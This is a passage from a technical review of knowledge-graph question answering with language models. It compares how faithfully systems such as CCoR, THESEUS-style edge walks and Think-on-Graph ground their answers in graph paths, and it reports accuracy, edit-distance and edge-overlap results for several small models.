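Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph both have access to the graph, but on CWQ their KGR scores for using it are little more than a third of the maximum. Much of CCoR's lead in KGR comes from its constraint chain. Without the chain, its KGR falls from 69.1% to 49.8% and its F1 from 57.8% to 52.0%. On 500 CWQ questions with constraints, switching from GPT-4.1-mini to the newer GPT-5.4-mini also raised CCoR's KGR from 61.9% to 77.3%, but F1 rose only from 62.3% to 65.1%.

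The weights suit CCoR well, because its program either returns the result of a query or falls back on the language model. They are harder to apply to RoG, where a language model always writes the answer. Half credit seems fair, but RoG would get it whether the model copied the answer from a retrieved chain or ignored the chains.

Faithful-F1 also multiplies two averages, so it can't show whether the grounded answers are the correct ones. Suppose two systems each take half their answers from the graph and get half their questions right. The first system's correct answers all come from the graph, and the second's all come from memory. Both have a Faithful-F1 of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying weight and F1 for each question before averaging would give 0.5 for the first system and 0 for the second.

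## Small language models limited to existing edges

To determine where each answer came from, Liu and colleagues needed a record of what their program had done. Another approach is to let a language model answer only by walking through the graph. Hernandez and colleagues tried this with eight small models in *The Path Matters*. A model's answer is the entity where it stops, so the displayed walk always leads to the answer. But the walk doesn't show why the model chose each edge, and the model can still reach the right entity by the wrong route.

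### One numbered edge at a time

The setting is called THESEUS, and Hernandez and colleagues introduced it in *Theseus in the Graph*. A system receives a graph, a question and a topic entity, and has to walk to an answer without knowing how many steps it needs. One of their questions is "Who is the nephew of the son of the husband of Penelope?" The walk starts at Penelope, and a program shows the language model a numbered list of the edges that leave her, such as:

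1. (Penelope, husband, Christopher)
2. (Penelope, son, Arthur)
3. (Penelope, daughter, Victoria)

The model outputs a number and a decision on whether to stop. The program follows the chosen edge and, if the walk continues, lists the edges that leave the next entity. The model receives this list along with the question and the path so far. It can stop without taking another edge, and the program ends any walk that reaches three or four steps, depending on the dataset.

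GCR also limits a language model to existing edges, but a second model then writes the answer freely. Here no model writes an answer, so one that memorized the answer "Colin" in training can use it only by finding edges that lead to him. MINERVA, the reinforcement learning agent, has the same restriction, but these language models are frozen, which means their weights are not trained for the task.

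As with MINERVA, memory can still influence which edge a model chooses, because each option shows the entity at the far end. Another question is where the institution that educated the founder of the fashion house Miu Miu has its headquarters. At the last step, a model might choose the edge from the University of Milan to Milan because its relation is "headquarters location" or because the model associates Miu Miu with Milan, and the walk would look the same in both cases.

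The walks also come without stated reasons. Hernandez's group switched off the models' optional reasoning modes so that some models wouldn't get more computation than others. The results may therefore underestimate what the models could do with those modes on.

### Edit distance and edge overlap

Suppose a model answers the question about Penelope by going directly from her to her son Arthur, and then to his nephew Colin. Colin is the right answer, but the path is spurious because it skips the husband.

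Path edit distance counts how many edges one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the walk into the reference path. Two edges match only if they have the same head, relation and tail. The reference path has three edges:

- (Penelope, husband, Christopher)
- (Christopher, son, Arthur)
- (Arthur, nephew, Colin)

The walk has two edges, (Penelope, son, Arthur) and (Arthur, nephew, Colin). Its last edge matches the last edge of the reference path. Replacing the first edge and inserting another gives the reference path, so the edit distance is 2, where 0 is an exact match.

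Edge overlap ignores order. If $\hat E$ is the set of edges in the walk and $E^*$ is the set in the reference path, it is the F1 score

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\hat E \cap E^*|}{|\hat E| + |E^*|} = \frac{2 \times 1}{2 + 3} = 0.4$$

A walk that ends at the wrong person can score better than this. Suppose a model follows the reference path as far as Arthur but chooses his niece, Charlotte, next. Only the last edge is wrong, so the edit distance is 1 and the overlap is 2/3. These measures therefore add information beyond answer accuracy, but on questions with a single answer they use only one reference path, so any other legitimate route counts as wrong.

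Two baselines that ignore the question help interpret the scores. The random walk picks each edge at random until it reaches the step limit. The shortest-path baseline is given the accepted answers and follows a shortest path to one of them, so it always reaches a correct answer.

The baseline's shortest route to the answer may not match the question. The graph has no "grandson" relation, so a shortest route from Penelope to Colin takes two edges. One such route goes through her daughter Victoria to Victoria's son. It ends at the right person but shares no edge with the reference path, with an overlap of 0 and an edit distance of 3. A model can therefore beat the baseline by following the reference paths more closely than the shortest routes do.

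### Accuracy and path scores for eight models

Hernandez's group used two datasets. KINSHIP is a graph of two families with 24 people and 112 triples, and has 101 test questions. MQUAKE-ST is a fixed extract of Wikidata with about 724,000 triples. Its single-answer test has 1,504 questions that need two to four hops, and entities along its reference paths have 45 outgoing edges on average. A random walk ends at the right answer about 9% of the time on KINSHIP and 0.6% on MQUAKE-ST.

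The models have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and can run on a local computer, so their scores don't measure how well the strongest models of 2026 would navigate a knowledge graph. In the main test, the prompt included one worked example of a complete walk with the right choice at each step.

| Model or baseline | KINSHIP accuracy | Edit distance | Edge overlap | MQUAKE-ST accuracy | Edit distance | Edge overlap |
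|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 94.1% | 0.21 | 0.94 | 89.4% | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91.1% | 0.16 | 0.96 | 72.8% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 0.45 | 0.86 | 82.4% | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.3% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 66.6% | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 55.4% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 37.3% | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 35.1% | 2.23 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 34.7% | 1.45 | 0.53 | 29.7% | 1.52 | 0.51 |
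| OLMo-3 7B | 33.7% | 1.31 | 0.64 | 17.3% | 2.32 | 0.41 |
| Shortest path | – | 2.10 | 0.22 | – | 1.67 | 0.38 |
| Random walk | – | 2.55 | 0.13 | – | 3.38 | 0.03 |

On KINSHIP, Ministral 3 is the most accurate model, but Gemma 4 follows the reference paths most closely. The paper presents this as evidence that accuracy and closeness to the reference paths can favor different models. But Ministral answered only three more questions correctly, and Gemma's walks needed only five fewer edits in total to match the reference paths across the 101 questions. Each figure also comes from a single run. On MQUAKE-ST, Ministral leads on every measure.

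The trained agents in *Theseus in the Graph* are much better evidence. An adapted version of MINERVA, trained on answers alone, averaged 94.1% on KINSHIP, the same as Ministral. But its edit distance was 2.17, more than ten times Ministral's and slightly worse than the shortest-path baseline's. SQUIRE, an agent that learns from the reference paths, had a lower edit distance, 1.69, but answered only 40.9% of the questions correctly.

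Stopping is a separate skill from choosing edges. Llama 3.1 used nearly all four of its allowed decisions on almost every MQUAKE-ST question, although the reference paths average only 2.5 edges, so it probably continued past many right answers. Phi-4 Mini made only 1.8 decisions per question and must often have stopped too soon. Llama was more accurate and had higher edge overlap, but Phi had the better edit distance, so the two path measures can also disagree with each other.

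The worked example had mixed effects. It raised Ministral's accuracy on MQUAKE-ST from 76.1% to 89.4% and lowered its edit distance to the reference paths from 0.83 to 0.36. Granite 3.3 became less accurate, strayed further from the reference paths and took more steps. Llama's accuracy rose from 25.7% to 35.1%, but its edit distance worsened from 2.17 to 2.23. Llama may have reached some of the additional right answers by other routes, or its unsuccessful walks may have become worse. Reporting edit distance separately for right and wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations.

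Llama mostly has trouble finding the path, since it can usually read the answer from a path it is given. When Hernandez's group gave it the reference path for each question, it answered 93.0% of them correctly. This task is much easier because the path already ends at the answer.

### Searching with Think-on-Graph

Many language-model systems search the graph first and then write an answer. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, describe an influential one that needs no training. The model identifies the topic entities, and then each round of the search has three steps:

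1. A program lists the relations attached to the current entities, and the model keeps the most promising ones.
2. The program lists the entities those relations lead to, and the model again keeps the best.
3. The model judges whether the paths found so far are enough to answer the question. If they are, it writes the answer, and if not, another round begins.

The search usually keeps three paths and runs for up to three rounds. If the model still rates the paths as insufficient after the last round, it answers from what it learned in training. With $N$ paths and $D$ rounds, answering a question takes at most $2ND + D + 1$ calls to the model, or 22 with these settings. On WebQSP, GPT-4 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly with this search and 67.3% with chain-of-thought alone.

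The model's written answer can include facts that are not in the path. One CWQ question asks for the home state of the team whose fight song is "Renegade". The best path leads only from the song to the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the model correctly adds on its own that the team is from Pennsylvania. The path still helped, because the model had answered Florida without the graph.

Sun and colleagues examined their correct answers on three datasets. About 20% relied on the model's own knowledge alone, and another 7% combined that knowledge with a path, as in the "Renegade" example. They also compared the relations on the explored paths with those in the annotated queries. For about 30% of the correct answers, the explored paths included every annotated relation, and for about 21% they included none.

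Small models benefit much less from this search. Cheng, Chew and Chen (2025), in *The Role of Exploration Modules in Small Language Models*, tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on CWQ was 21.7% with Think-on-Graph and 21.9% with chain-of-thought without the graph. When GPT-4.1 searched the graph and the small models only wrote the answers, they scored 15.9 points higher on CWQ and 23.8 points higher on WebQSP than with chain-of-thought.

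Cheng and colleagues conclude that exploring the graph is the bottleneck. Replacing the small models' own selections with those of a simple text-similarity model also helped. The best such model raised average accuracy on WebQSP from 46.4% to 53.8%. But Sun's group found that a similar replacement lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 76.2% to 66.3%.

### Written answers that beat their own search

Hernandez's group tested a version of Think-on-Graph on single-answer MQUAKE-ST with their three strongest models. They kept the four-step limit and allowed movement only along outgoing edges. The table compares the basic walk, with its worked example, to a search that keeps one path.

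| Model | Walk ends at answer | Search ends at answer | Written answer correct after search | Edit distance, walk | Edit distance, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 89.4% | 30.3% | 48.3% | 0.36 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.4% | 54.7% | 70.0% | 0.52 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.8% | 28.9% | 41.2% | 0.68 | 1.44 |

All three models did worse with the search, although it used more model calls. Even without the worked example, the basic walk ended at the answer more often, in 58.8% to 76.1% of cases. So small models can be good at choosing among listed edges and still do badly when they have to run the whole search. This complicates the conclusion of Cheng's group, because the procedure itself could be part of what limits performance. But Cheng's group tested older models on a different graph, so the two studies aren't enough to decide the question.

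Hernandez and colleagues don't attribute the drop to the search alone. Their version of Think-on-Graph also changes the prompts, separates the choice of relation from the choice of entity, discards paths, has the model judge when the evidence is sufficient, and adds a written answer. Any of these changes could have contributed to the drop, and testing them separately would show which ones did. Scoring the last entity also puts Think-on-Graph at a disadvantage, because the search may stop as soon as the model judges that it can finish the answer itself.

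Qwen3's search ended at the right entity for 54.7% of questions, but its written answer was right for 70.0%. So for at least 15.3% of questions, more than a fifth of those it answered correctly, the displayed path ended at the wrong entity. Someone who saw only the written answers would overestimate how well the search had worked.

The authors conclude that writing an answer can make up for a poor search, but their figures don't show how. The model may have supplied a missing last step, as with Pennsylvania, or recalled the whole answer from training. Recall is a realistic possibility because Canedo's larger models could answer some Wikidata questions without any triples. The search may also have gone one step past the right entity, and the model could then have read the answer off the path. The paper also doesn't give its rule for marking written answers, and a lenient rule would widen the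 gap.

When the search keeps three paths, Qwen3's gap grows to 30 points, with 39.3% of searches ending at the right entity and 69.3% of written answers correct. This larger gap is harder to interpret because only the top path counts towards the 39.3%, while the model can use all three to write its answer.

Two checks on the one-path runs would narrow down the causes. If the written answer appears earlier on the path, the search probably went too far. If it doesn't appear there, asking the model the same question without the graph would show whether it could have answered from memory.
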